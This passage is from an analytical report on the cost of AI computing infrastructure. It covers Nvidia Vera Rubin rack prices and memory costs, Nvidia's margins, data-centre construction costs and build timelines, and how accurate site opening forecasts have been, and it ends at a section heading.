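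The rest of the rack also needs memory. Its ordinary processors (CPUs) use a type called LPDDR5X, and its storage drives use flash memory, whose price rose about elevenfold between April 2023 and May 2026, according to Bernstein. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million* reports a Morgan Stanley estimate that a Vera Rubin rack contains about $2 million worth of memory, more than five times as much as a GB300 rack.

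Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, described "extreme pricing conditions in memory" on Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) in August. She said prices had risen more than the company expected and would rise further the following year. Nvidia responded by ordering far ahead. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in one quarter, mainly for memory, according to Nvidia's *Q2FY27 CFO Commentary*. They reached $390 billion the next quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

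Memory prices can also fall a long way, as flash prices did before their 2023 low. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make nearly all high-bandwidth memory, and high prices give them a reason to build more factories. Bernstein estimates that memory and storage account for $3.2 million of a $9.1 million Vera Rubin rack, or 35%. Halving the price of both would cut the cost of the rack by almost 18%, even if Nvidia's dollar profit stayed the same. Halving the price of the high-bandwidth memory alone would save only 6%.

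### Vera Rubin

Nvidia began shipping Vera Rubin racks in August 2026. Each contains 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 of Nvidia's Vera CPUs. Sales reached $20 billion in the quarter that ended in October, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026).

Nvidia doesn't publish prices for its racks, so outsiders rely on estimates. A source told Tom's Hardware $7 million in March, and Morgan Stanley later estimated $7.8 million. Bernstein's estimate of $9.1 million is higher mainly because it assumes 2027 memory prices. In July, analysts' estimates ranged from $6 million to $9 million (MPAK, 2026, *ИИ-стойка Nvidia Rubin Ultra будет стоить около 21 млн долларов*). Nvidia told investors in August that price increases would take effect in the first quarter of its 2028 financial year, so prices will probably rise again in early 2027.

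A GB300 rack costs about $4 million and also has 72 GPUs. The comparison below uses Nvidia's ratings without sparsity. In the last two columns, 1 means no change.

| | GB300 rack | Vera Rubin rack | Ratio | Ratio per dollar at $7.8 million | Ratio per dollar at $9.1 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16-bit speed (quadrillion operations/s) | 180 | 288 | 1.6 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| 8-bit speed (quadrillion operations/s) | 360 | 1,260 | 3.5 | 1.79 | 1.54 |
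| 4-bit speed (quadrillion operations/s) | 1,080 | 2,520 | 2.3 | 1.20 | 1.03 |
| High-bandwidth memory speed (TB/s) | 576 | 1,400 | 2.4 | 1.25 | 1.07 |
| High-bandwidth memory capacity (TB) | 20.7 | 20.7 | 1.0 | 0.51 | 0.44 |

At Morgan Stanley's price, a dollar spent on the Rubin rack buys 79% more 8-bit speed than one spent on the GB300, 20% more 4-bit speed and 18% less 16-bit speed. It also buys only half as much memory capacity, which matters for long agent conversations that fill a chip's memory. The two racks came out about a year apart, so only the 8-bit gain exceeds the measured trend of 49% a year. Nvidia's headline 4-bit figure for the Rubin rack, 3,600 quadrillion operations per second, assumes sparsity.

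The chip looks better value than the rack. Morgan Stanley and Bernstein both put a Rubin GPU at $55,000, while Epoch AI's figures imply about $43,000 for a GB300. On Epoch AI's measure of speed multiplied by bits, Rubin provides about 2.5 trillion bit-operations per second per dollar, 79% more than the GB300. But Bernstein lists high-bandwidth memory separately, at about $15,000 per chip in 2027, and adding that to Rubin's price reduces the gain to 41%. A forecast based on chip prices would also leave out the rising cost of CPU memory and storage drives, which rack buyers have to pay for.

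Nvidia claims much larger gains. In July 2026, it announced that producing a million tokens on Vera Rubin costs about one-tenth as much as on its GB200 rack, and that Vera Rubin produces roughly ten times as many tokens per megawatt (Hsiao, 2026, *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72*). Both figures are for one open model, Kimi K2 Thinking, with 32,000 tokens of input and 8,000 of output.

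The two claims are consistent. Bernstein estimates that a gigawatt of data centre costs 17% more with Rubin than with Blackwell. If the Rubin data centre produces ten times as many tokens, the capital cost per token falls by a factor of 10 / 1.17, or 8.5. The claim about cost therefore depends almost entirely on the claim about output. In Bernstein's figures, peak 8-bit speed per gigawatt roughly doubles, which leaves a factor of almost five to explain.

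Part of the explanation is that Nvidia made the comparison for "highly interactive" use, in which each user gets an answer quickly. A chip is most efficient when it handles many users' requests together, because it can use each number it reads from memory for all of them, but larger groups slow down each user's answer. When answers have to arrive fast, an older rack can serve only a few users at a time, so a rack with faster memory and connections has a large advantage. The advantage should be smaller for work that can wait, such as processing documents overnight.

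A month later, Kress claimed a 35-fold reduction in cost per token compared with the GB300, a better machine than the GB200. Nvidia's product page gives a factor of 35 only for output per megawatt when Vera Rubin works alongside racks of chips from Groq, a company that Nvidia partnered with in 2025. Kress's figure probably includes those racks. On the same call, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that adding Groq's chips makes answers faster but raises the cost per token, and that most data centres would use Vera Rubin alone. Applying the factor of 35 to all AI work would therefore greatly overestimate the saving. A buyer with a mixture of work could more safely start with the gains in the table and allow for software that gets closer to peak speed.

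### Nvidia's margin

Forecasters can project the seller's share of the price separately, using the gross margin that Nvidia reports every quarter. It was 74.8% in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, up from 73.4% a year earlier. Nvidia expects 71% to 72% in the next quarter, when its reported costs will include more of the increase in memory prices, and 72% to 73% in the following financial year, once its own price increases take effect.

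Nvidia's past guidance has been fairly accurate. On Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Kress said the company was working to hold its margin in the mid-seventies despite rising costs. Nvidia then reported about 75% in each of the first three quarters of the next financial year. If the fourth quarter comes in at 71.5%, the revenue-weighted average for that year will be about 74%. In August, Nvidia predicted a margin of 73.5% to 74.5% for the October quarter, and the result was slightly above that range.

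Small changes in the margin noticeably affect prices. At the same production cost, a fall in the margin from 75% to 72.5% lowers the price by 9%, and a fall from 75% to 50% would halve it. In the financial year that ended in January 2023, before the AI boom, Nvidia's margin was about 57%. A return to that level from 72.5% would cut prices by 36%. Buyers would get 57% more computing per dollar, a one-time gain slightly larger than a year's progress at the recent trend.

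Nvidia's largest customers have reason to push for such a cut, since several of them design their own chips. Google's TPUs now have outside buyers too. In December 2025, Broadcom said the AI company Anthropic had ordered $21 billion worth of TPU racks. On Nvidia's August call, an analyst pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic, both backed by Nvidia, were also designing chips. Huang replied that many custom chips only run finished models for one cloud or service, while Nvidia's handle every stage of AI work and are available in every cloud.

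Huang's argument is stronger for smaller customers than for the largest ones. In the October quarter, $47.5 billion of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue came from smaller clouds, industry and other businesses, most of which can't afford to design their own chips. That revenue had almost tripled in a year. But these customers could still buy or rent Google's TPUs, so chips sold or rented to other companies threaten Nvidia's margin more widely than chips that Google or Amazon keep for their own use.

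Shortages protect the margin for now. Nvidia said in August that its customers' forecasts implied its revenue would double in the next financial year, but that supply would limit growth to about 70%. It expected supply to remain the bottleneck until at least the end of that year, in January 2028. Rivals need the same scarce parts. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. Even a competitor with a better design has to obtain memory, and Nvidia has already ordered much of what it needs for the next few years.

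Competition may also push Nvidia to help customers in ways that don't reduce its gross margin. It has invested nearly $50 billion in leading AI companies and guarantees part of the revenue of some data centres, which makes it easier for their owners to borrow. This support lowers customers' cost of capital, and therefore the yearly cost of each chip, without changing the reported selling price. Until supply catches up with demand, Nvidia's gross margin will probably stay in the low seventies and depend more on memory prices than on rivals.

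## What a data centre costs to build

AI chips have become much better value, but the buildings that house them have become more expensive. The *2026 Global Data Center Market Outlook* from JLL, a property services company, puts the average cost of construction worldwide at $7.7 million per megawatt in 2020 and $10.7 million in 2025, an increase of 39%. Like most construction figures, these exclude the computers.

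### What each figure covers

Published costs for North America range from under $9 million to more than $50 million per megawatt, mostly because they cover different things. JLL's series covers the shell and core, meaning the building with its basic power and cooling but no computers. JLL prices a 50-megawatt, air-cooled site with one tenant and excludes land. It adds 10% for liquid cooling and, in the Americas, 20% for a building with several storeys. Tenants pay up to $25 million more per megawatt to fit out the space for AI. JLL forecasts a shell-and-core cost of $11.3 million per megawatt for 2026, so the total could reach about $36 million.

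Turner & Townsend, which manages construction projects, publishes an index of data centre construction costs in dollars per watt ($1 per watt is $1 million per megawatt). According to Global Construction Review, the index covers the building, its mechanical and electrical equipment, and the contractor's overheads, margin and contingency, but not land or computers. The 2026 edition compares the cost of a standard 60-megawatt design in 62 markets. Technical Review Middle East's *Middle East ranked most cost-competitive for data centre builds* gives costs from $5.79 per watt in Shanghai to $18.28 in Tokyo.

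The property firm Cushman & Wakefield's 2026 guide estimates that a new data centre in the US or Canada costs $8.9 million to $23.3 million per megawatt, including land but not AI chips, according to CRE Daily's *Data Center Construction Costs Jump 21% Since 2024*. Land makes up only 7% of that. Contingencies, the money set aside for surprises, make up 16%, so a project that goes smoothly could cost noticeably less than its budget.

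Epoch AI estimates that a data centre costs $44 million in total per megawatt of server power: $30 million for computers and $14 million for the land, building, equipment and labour. Bernstein estimates that Nvidia's Rubin chips add 17%, which would bring the total to about $51 million.

ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* gives a much lower total. It estimates that a 400-megawatt American site would cost $4 billion to build and $5.6 billion to fill with GB200 racks, or $24 million per megawatt. But that estimate is per megawatt of facility power and leaves out the network between racks. Epoch AI's figure is closer to $30 million per megawatt of facility power.

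| Figure | What it covers | What it leaves out | Million dollars per megawatt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JLL, 2026 forecast | Shell and core, world average | Land, computers | 11.3 |
| Turner & Townsend index, 2026 | Building, equipment, contractor's costs | Land, computers | 5.8 to 18.3 |
| Cushman & Wakefield guide, 2026 | Whole new site in the US or Canada | AI chips | 8.9 to 23.3 |
| JLL, shell and core plus AI fit-out | Building and computers | Land | up to 36 |
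| ChinaTalk, US site | Building and racks, per megawatt of facility power | Network between racks | 24 |
| Epoch AI, per megawatt of server power | Everything | – | 44 (30 + 14) |
| The same, per megawatt of IT power | Everything | – | 38.6 (26.3 + 12.3) |

If JLL is counting megawatts of IT power, as is usual in the property trade, its total of $36 million is about 7% below Epoch AI's $38.6 million. Adding JLL's 10% for liquid cooling closes almost half the gap.

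Sale prices are a poor guide to building costs. MSCI's *Capital Trends* (2026) shows that more than a third of American data-centre sales in 2024 were for less than $2.5 million per megawatt. In 2025 fewer than 10% were, and the largest group, nearly 35%, sold for $10 million to $15 million per megawatt. Construction costs did not rise several-fold in a year, so the mix of properties sold must have changed. The largest deal of 2025, for Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana, implied a price of just over $15 million per megawatt.

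### How fast construction costs have risen

JLL's series rose by 6.8% a year between 2020 and 2025. US consumer prices rose by roughly a quarter over the same period, so the real increase was about 2% a year. Turner & Townsend's index rose at a similar nominal pace. Costs rose by 6% in 2023, according to Data Centre Solutions' *Data centre sector eyes key emerging markets to deliver on soaring demand*. Turner & Townsend's *Data centre construction cost trends* reports a rise of 9% in its 2024 index and 5.5% in 2025 for traditional air-cooled sites.

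The increase has since sped up in the US. International Business Times' *US Data Center Construction Costs Surge 13%* (2026), citing Turner & Townsend's latest index, reports that construction costs there rose by 13% in 2026, about three times the average rate of the past decade. IREI's *Data center construction costs rise 21% per-MW* (2026) reports that costs per megawatt rose by an average of 21% between Cushman & Wakefield's guide from the fourth quarter of 2024 and the one announced in August 2026. If the two guides are twenty months apart, that is about 12% a year, close to Turner & Townsend's figure. General inflation was roughly 5% over that period, so the real increase was about 15%.

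Most of this is specific to data centres. Bousquin (2026), in *Turner’s cost benchmark surged 5.2% in Q2*, reported that the cost of American buildings in general rose by 5.2% in the year to mid-2026. (That index comes from Turner, a building contractor unconnected with Turner & Townsend.)

JLL had forecast that the world average would rise by 6% in 2026. The nearest check is Turner & Townsend's index, in which US costs rose by 13%. That was more than twice the global increase, so the global increase was below 6.5%. JLL's forecast was therefore about right for the world but much too low for the US, which has about 45% of the world's data-centre capacity by JLL's figures. Turner & Townsend made a similar mistake in 2025, when it expected costs to "climb modestly through 2026".

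The people Turner & Townsend surveyed in 2025 were more pessimistic, with 60% expecting costs to rise by 5% to 15% in 2026 and 21% expecting more than 15%. In the 2026 survey, 20% reported increases above 15%, about the same share as had expected them, and 52% reported increases above 6%.

Costs have risen much faster in some cities than in others, which a world average doesn't show. Between the 2025 and 2026 editions of the index, the cost per watt rose by 6% in Singapore, 13% in Silicon Valley and 20% in Tokyo. Exchange rates account for some of the differences, because the index is in dollars. Turner & Townsend noted in 2025 that a weaker dollar was pushing European cities up its ranking. A forecast for AI data centres should start from the places where companies are building them, so at present it should give the American rate a large weight.

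### Why construction has become more expensive

Much of the cost of building a data centre goes on power and cooling equipment. McKinsey's *Beyond compute* (2025) estimates that power equipment makes up 35% to 40% of the capital cost, excluding computers, and cooling equipment another 12% to 18%. Core and shell construction makes up only 12% to 15%.

Prices for this equipment have risen unevenly. According to CRE Daily, the price of switchgear (the switches and circuit breakers that control high-power circuits) rose by 60% between December 2021 and early 2026, or about 12% a year. Copper rose by 46%, generators and motors by 33%, and cooling equipment by 32%. Transformers rose by 29%, or about 6% a year, which is no faster than construction costs as a whole. They are better known for long waiting times, which add to a site's cost and delay its income.

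A large rise in the price of one component can have little effect on the total cost. In Bernstein's breakdown in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, transformers make up about 5% of the cost of a site, including its computers. Generators and turbines make up about 6%, and backup power supplies about 4%. If the 5% for transformers already includes a 29% price rise, that rise accounts for about 1% of the total.

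Liquid cooling has changed what a data centre consists of. Turner & Townsend finds that liquid-cooled sites in the US cost 7% to 10% more than air-cooled ones of similar IT capacity, and it publishes the share of each type's cost that goes to each part. Multiplying the liquid-cooled shares by 1.085, the middle of that range, puts the two on the same scale:

| Part | Air-cooled | Liquid-cooled | Change |
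| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Electrical | 54 | 52.1 | −4% |
| Mechanical, including cooling | 22 | 35.8 | +63% |
| Building and architecture | 14 | 9.8 | −30% |
| Contractor's overheads and fees | 10 | 10.9 | +9% |
| Total | 100 | 108.5 | +8.5% |

The mechanical equipment costs over 60% more, and savings on the building and the electrical equipment offset just under half of the increase. Dense racks need less floor space, and some AI sites can manage with less backup power than a cloud data centre that has promised customers uninterrupted service. The switch to liquid cooling happens only once, so it raises the average cost while the mix of new sites is changing and then stops adding to cost growth.

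On-site power generation is a newer expense. Waits for a grid connection now average more than four years in the main markets, according to JLL, so developers are buying gas turbines and batteries, at first as a stopgap but increasingly for permanent use. Some places, including Texas and Ireland, have rules that push new sites to generate their own power. These sites pay for fuel and machinery in place of part of their electricity bill, so a forecast that adds those costs to a full electricity bill counts some of the power twice.

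Higher wages can also raise construction costs. Electricians in Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI has one of its largest data centres, have been moving to sites that pay at least three times as much, according to a CNBC report cited in Voltgrid News' *Data Center Labor Shortage* (2026). That example covers only one town, and the same article's estimate that 349,000 more workers are needed in 2026 covers all American construction. McKinsey puts labour, engineering and design together at 22% to 25% of the cost of a data centre without its computers, so a 20% rise in that item would add 4% to 5% to construction costs. International Business Times reported that Paul Barry, who leads Turner & Townsend's data-centre work in North America, said contractors were also building extra financial protection into their prices.

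Cushman & Wakefield's *Data Center Development Cost Guide* (2026) puts the pipeline of American projects at nearly $2.3 trillion. About $492 billion of that is under construction, and the rest is planned or precommitted. Even if developers cancel many of the planned projects, demand for electricians and switchgear will probably remain high for several years.

### What could bring the cost down

Standard designs let a developer buy the same equipment and do the same work many times. Turner & Townsend finds that very large campuses with several connected buildings achieve economies of scale that smaller or piecemeal projects rarely do. But a standard design helps only while the racks inside stay roughly the same, and each generation of Nvidia's racks has needed more power and cooling than the last.

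Factory-built modules are rooms or equipment skids that arrive with wiring and pipes installed. JLL describes them as the industry's response to delays, according to DCNN's *Global data centre build-out projected to require $3tn*. They move work from the building site, where electricians are scarce, to a factory. They still contain the same transformers, switchgear and chillers, so the saving comes mainly from labour. If modules cut the cost of labour, engineering and design by a third, construction would cost 7% to 8% less, and a site including its computers would cost about 2.5% less.

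Cheaper locations offer a larger saving. *India's data-centre allure costs at least a third lower* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) gives costs of $6 million to $7 million per megawatt in India and $10 million to $14 million in the US. TechNode Global reports Cushman & Wakefield's mid-range costs for Asia as $6.5 million in Taiwan, $7.1 million in mainland China and $16 million in Japan. Costs also vary within the US, where Turner & Townsend's 2025 index had Charlotte, North Carolina, at $9.5 million per megawatt and Silicon Valley at $13.3 million. Building at $6.5 million per megawatt instead of $12 million would save 14% of Epoch AI's $38 million per megawatt, provided the owner can buy the same chips at the same price.

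China shows why that condition matters. ChinaTalk estimates that a 400-megawatt site would cost $1.6 billion less to build there than in the US. The best chips in its comparison that the US would let a Chinese company buy were Nvidia's older H200s. Filling the Chinese site with H200s would cost $13.8 billion, compared with $5.6 billion for GB200 racks in the American site. ChinaTalk calculates that the Chinese site would still do 9% less training work.

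New equipment factories would ease the shortage of transformers, generators and cooling machinery. If they brought prices for all three back to December 2021 levels, the cost of a site including its computers would fall by 3% to 4%, based on Bernstein's breakdown of costs. That saving is equivalent to about 11% of construction costs, and cheaper switchgear would add to it. But manufacturers have reason to be cautious, because a factory takes years to pay for itself and data-centre orders could fall before it does.

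### Why buildings don't follow the chips' learning curve

Since 2020, the cost per megawatt of building a data centre has risen in real terms, even as the industry built more than ever. Construction costs over this period have therefore not followed a learning curve, also called Wright's law, in which unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles.

Part of the reason is that chip costs are measured per operation and data centre costs per megawatt. Chip designers can get more operations from the same area of silicon, so the cost of each operation falls even when the chip becomes more expensive. A data centre delivers electricity and removes heat. A megawatt is a fixed amount of power, and supplying it takes about as much copper this year as it did last year.

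Data-centre capacity also doubles much more slowly than AI computing capacity. JLL expects the world's data-centre capacity to go from about 103 gigawatts in 2025 to 200 in 2030, roughly one doubling in five years. The world's 8-bit AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026, which is 1.4 doublings. If each doubling of data-centre capacity cut building costs by 10%, the saving would be only about 2% a year, which a single year of higher wages could cancel. Transformers and switchgear are older still, and manufacturers have made so many that even a large order from data centres adds little to the total.

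Some learning does take place, but it is local. Lagos entered Turner & Townsend's index in 2024 as the seventh most expensive market, because developers had to set up supply chains and train workers from scratch. A year later it was 27th, at $10.50 per watt. Such gains are hard to transfer to another city, where different contractors work under different rules. During a boom, developers' costs can rise even as crews become more efficient, because suppliers and skilled workers can charge more.

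Buildings do get cheaper when their cost is measured per unit of computing instead of per unit of power. In Bernstein's figures, peak 8-bit speed per gigawatt roughly doubles between Blackwell and Rubin. If construction costs per megawatt rise by 13% in the same period, the building cost per unit of 8-bit speed still falls by 43%. That improvement comes entirely from the chips' energy efficiency.

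### A one-gigawatt site, year by year

The yearly cost model mentioned earlier, from Epoch AI, describes an American hyperscaler's site with one gigawatt of IT power, filled with GB200 racks and connected to the grid. Epoch AI's current capital costs and the inputs to the model come close to reproducing its total of $8.5 billion a year, or $8.5 million per megawatt:

| Item | Calculation | Billion dollars a year |
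| --- | --- | --- |
| Servers and networks | $26 billion × 0.24 | 6.2 |
| Building, power and cooling | $12 billion × 0.13 | 1.6 |
| Electricity | 1 million kW × 0.71 × 1.14 × 8,760 hours × 8.34 cents | 0.6 |
| Upkeep, staff, land, water and taxes | Remainder | 0.1 |
| Total | | 8.5 |

The 0.24 and 0.13 are the capital recovery factors explained earlier. For electricity, 0.71 is the average share of full power that the computers draw, and 1.14 adds cooling and losses averaged over a year. The last item is so small that rounding in the others could change it severalfold.

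The annual total depends more on how long the computers last than on any plausible change in construction costs. At a 10% cost of capital, the recovery factor is 0.40 for a three-year life and 0.21 for seven years. Over three years, servers and networks cost $10.5 billion a year and the whole site costs $12.7 billion. Over seven, those figures fall to $5.3 billion and $7.6 billion. Epoch AI's own totals are $13 billion and $7 billion. By either set of estimates, retiring the computers early costs the owner far more than a few extra years of use would save.

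An older version of the model, which described a 100-megawatt site with H100 servers, gave $10.8 million per megawatt. Epoch AI changed the size, the servers and several prices at once, so the drop to $8.5 million doesn't measure a trend.

With the share-of-cost rule, the table also shows how much a price cut would save. Accelerators make up about three-quarters of the price of a GB300 rack, by the earlier estimates, but a smaller share of the full computer bill, which includes the network. The second row below uses an assumed share of 60%.

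| What halves in price | Saving on the upfront $38 billion | Saving on the yearly $8.5 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All servers and networks | 34% | 37% |
| Accelerators alone | 21% | 22% |
| Construction | 16% | 9% |
| Electricity | none | 3% |

Halving the price of accelerators would therefore save more than twice as much per year as halving the cost of construction. Construction costs are rising, and another 13% increase would add about $200 million to the yearly cost of a new gigawatt of capacity. If servers and networks improved as fast as Epoch AI's 49% trend for chips, the yearly charge for the same amount of computing would fall by about $2 billion.

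## How long a data centre takes to build and how to predict its opening

In that model, the servers and networks for a gigawatt of capacity cost their owner about $6.2 billion a year. That cost starts when the equipment arrives, even if the site has no electricity to run it, so a cost forecast also needs an opening date. Developers often miss the opening dates they announce.

### From buying land to running computers

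A developer buys or leases land, applies for a grid connection or plans its own power plant, and gets zoning and air-quality permits. It also orders transformers, switchgear and chillers, which can take longer to arrive than the building takes to put up. Crews then clear the land, erect the frame and roof, and install the power and cooling equipment. Finally, workers install the racks and network, and engineers test everything under load, a step called commissioning. Getting from the land purchase to a finished data centre can take more than four years, according to Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, an article for SemiAnalysis. Construction is the shorter part, typically taking 12 to 18 months according to Sightline Climate, a firm that tracks data-centre projects, as reported in Axios' *Global AI data center boom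 hits delays*.

Many of these stages run side by side, so a site can open only once the building is ready, it has enough power and the chips are in place. At large AI sites the power often comes last, in which case finishing the building early doesn't bring the opening forward. At Meta's Prometheus campus in Ohio, twelve tent-like buildings looked complete by the end of August 2026 but had no main power supply, according to Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*. Six of them may have to wait until the third quarter of 2028 for their gas plant.

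JLL puts the average wait for a grid connection at more than four years, but Knuhtsen and colleagues report waits of seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas. Speculative applications lengthen the queues. In April 2026, the Texas grid operator was assessing requests from large users for more than 410 gigawatts, nearly five times the state's record demand. Texas now charges at least $100,000 to study an application and requires applicants to prove they control the site, and speculative filings have started to slow.

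At least three of the seven American sites in OpenAI's Stargate programme will use on-site gas plants to avoid waiting for a grid connection, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). But there are long waits for power equipment too. GE Vernova, Hitachi Energy and Mitsubishi Electric are fully booked on their main equipment lines for three to four years, and suppliers quote three to five years for one transformer part, the tap-changer bushing. A factory that Hitachi Energy announced in September 2025 won't open until 2028.

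Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) got power quickly for Colossus 2, its Memphis data centre, from neighbouring Mississippi. SemiAnalysis reported that xAI bought a former power plant there, and that state regulators let it run gas turbines for up to 12 months without a permit. The permit for a permanent plant with 41 turbines took more than seven months of review, according to xAI, and arrived in March 2026. By then, the first chips had been running for about five months, based on dates in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*.

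On-site power has gone much worse at Oracle's Stargate site in New Mexico. The project's applications for two gas plants put each one just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the level above which stricter rules apply. State officials calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. Oracle switched to fuel cells in April 2026, but these also need gas, and the site has no pipeline. *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year* (Stan, 2026) reported that the state had twice refused the pipeline's route and that the pipeline's opening had slipped to February 2027. In September, *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center* (Wheatley, 2026) reported that Oracle had invoked the contract clause for events beyond a party's control.

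Forecasts for this site still differ widely. Oracle told investors in June to expect delivery in the first half of 2027, while Knuhtsen and colleagues don't expect the site to have power until 2029. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects more than 5 million H100-equivalents there by the end of 2028. It was last updated a week before the report of Oracle's notice.

Labour matters most once construction starts. At Stargate's Abilene site in Texas, thousands of people worked around the clock, and the developer announced that the first two buildings were operational 12 months after vertical construction began. *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* calls this the fastest build Cleanview has measured. Less experienced builders tend to underestimate the work that remains once the shell is up. The developer of a New Jersey site for the cloud company Nebius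 planned to deliver the first 50 megawatts in four months. The shell went up very quickly, but the power and cooling equipment took far longer, and Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that the job took 10 to 11 months.

### Dating a site from satellite images

In November 2025, Epoch AI reported that the large American sites it tracked had taken, or were expected to take, between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to one gigawatt of facility power. The one-year figure was xAI's own plan for Colossus 2, which was still unfinished.

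Epoch AI dates the start of construction from the first land clearing that appears in satellite images or permits. Free images, available about every three days, are sharp enough for this. Unless there is better evidence, it assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete, or later if cooling or power equipment is still missing. It estimates the site's power by counting the cooling units outside:

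IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from equipment other than the computers. Facility power is IT power multiplied by 1.2 for hyperscalers or 1.4 for other owners. Permits can be used to check the method's results. For a Google building in Omaha, the method gave 210.5 megawatts of cooling from seven towers, and a permit listed almost exactly the same capacity. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, about 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

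Satellite images can't show whether the computers inside are running. Buildings 3 and 4 at Abilene looked complete on 24 March 2026, and Epoch AI had expected them to be operating by 1 April. Three weeks later, Oracle posted that only 200 megawatts were in use, which matched the first two buildings. Epoch AI then moved its forecast for buildings 3 and 4 to late May, and its forecast for the last two buildings from July to November, according to its *Changelog*.

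The 150-day rule looks optimistic. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, about a site in Indiana, allows more than seven months between roof and operation for one group of buildings and about nine months for another. Drones with infrared cameras can show whether a building is operating. At Prometheus, one detected hot roof vents on four of the six tents in one group, while the adjacent power plant was running at 69% of capacity.

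### Five gigawatt sites a year later

Epoch AI's November 2025 article also forecast when five sites would reach one gigawatt of facility power. Converting its later estimates of IT power with the factors above gives these results:

| Site | Forecast for 1 GW | Result by the end of November 2026 | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | January 2026 | Reached in March | 2 months |
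| Colossus 2 (xAI) | February 2026 | Reached in June | 4 months |
| Fayetteville, Georgia (Microsoft) | March 2026, borderline | 0.76–0.89 GW, no growth planned | Unknown |
| Prometheus (Meta) | May 2026 | 0.81–0.95 GW, 1 GW due January–July 2027 | 8–14 months |
| Abilene (Oracle) | July 2026 | Probably reached in November | 4 months |

No site met its forecast date, even though Epoch AI made the forecasts only two to eight months ahead. Oracle confirmed in September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings at Abilene, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. The Abilene result is uncertain because the November date for the other two is an estimate, based on comparing their progress with that of an earlier building.

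The two sites still below one gigawatt may have fallen short partly because Epoch AI overestimated their size. In April 2026, it removed six Prometheus buildings from its count after an industry expert said they weren't part of the AI cluster. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* puts the Fayetteville site at 636 megawatts of IT power, close enough to the threshold that the true figure could be above it.

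Based on the newer dates, the time from land clearing to one gigawatt was 1.3 years for Colossus 2, 2.1 years for New Carlisle, and probably 2.4 years for Abilene. Prometheus, where clearing began in April 2022, would take about five years. The old range of 1 to 3.6 years was therefore too low at both ends.

Company announcements were further off. 3DTested quotes a post of 17 January 2026 that called Colossus 2 the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world". Epoch AI estimates that the site had 239 megawatts of IT power that month, or about a third of a gigawatt for the whole facility, and 1,246 megawatts of IT power by late November.

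Dates further ahead have slipped by more. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected Microsoft's largest site to be fully operational by September 2027, but Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now gives the second quarter of 2028.

### SynMax's test of listed dates

SynMax, a company that sells construction forecasts based on weekly satellite images, has tested opening dates on a larger sample. SynMax's *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?* covers 168 American projects, with 11 gigawatts of capacity, that its partner IIR Energy listed in September 2025 as due by the end of June 2026. Only 5.5 gigawatts arrived on time. Yet about 10 gigawatts opened in all, because 5.3 gigawatts came from projects that weren't in the database in September. (These two parts add up to slightly more than the total, which SynMax doesn't explain.)

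Adding up the listed capacity would have given a total only 10% too high, even though half of that capacity was late, because unlisted projects made up for most of it. That was partly luck, but it suggests that totals are easier to predict than individual openings.

SynMax gives each project an earliest, a median and a latest date, based on how long past projects took. The table groups the listed dates by how they compare with those estimates:

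| Listed opening date | Projects | Capacity (GW) | Share of capacity that was late |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before SynMax's earliest date | 12 | 2.2 | 99% |
| Between its earliest and median dates | 39 | 3.3 | 79% |
| Any date before its median, with 90 days' leeway | 100 | 7.5 | 69% |
| All other dates | 68 | 3.5 | about 9% |

The last row is what remains of the total, assuming that SynMax's phrase "successfully identified" means "late" in every row, as it does in the first. The 99% is based on only 12 projects, one of which, a 30-megawatt site, opened on time. SynMax's text gives an accuracy near 50% at the median date, but its table gives 69%. The higher figure is a modest improvement on assuming that every project will be late, which would have been right for half the capacity. The last row may be the most useful, because listed dates that SynMax's model rated plausible were nearly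 always right.

However, SynMax scored its own product and chose the period and categories itself. It also posted the results by 19 June, before the deadline used in the scoring. SynMax forecasts when construction will end, but it compared those forecasts with reported start-up dates, which are usually precise only to the quarter.

Projects that do start construction are being finished faster. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) examined 138 projects due in 2025 and found that the median build time had fallen by five months. Very large sites were finished at least as fast as smaller ones, which SynMax attributes partly to standard modular designs. The real gain may be smaller, because when the number of new sites is growing quickly, a sample chosen by opening year contains too many fast builds. Slower projects that started at the same time have later opening dates, so the sample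 leaves them out.

Developers' announcements are still unreliable, even though data centres now take less time to build. Developers claimed that nearly 600 projects, with more than 30 gigawatts of capacity, would open in 2026. By April, SynMax expected about 200 projects to open, with about 10 gigawatts.

### The dispute over 2026

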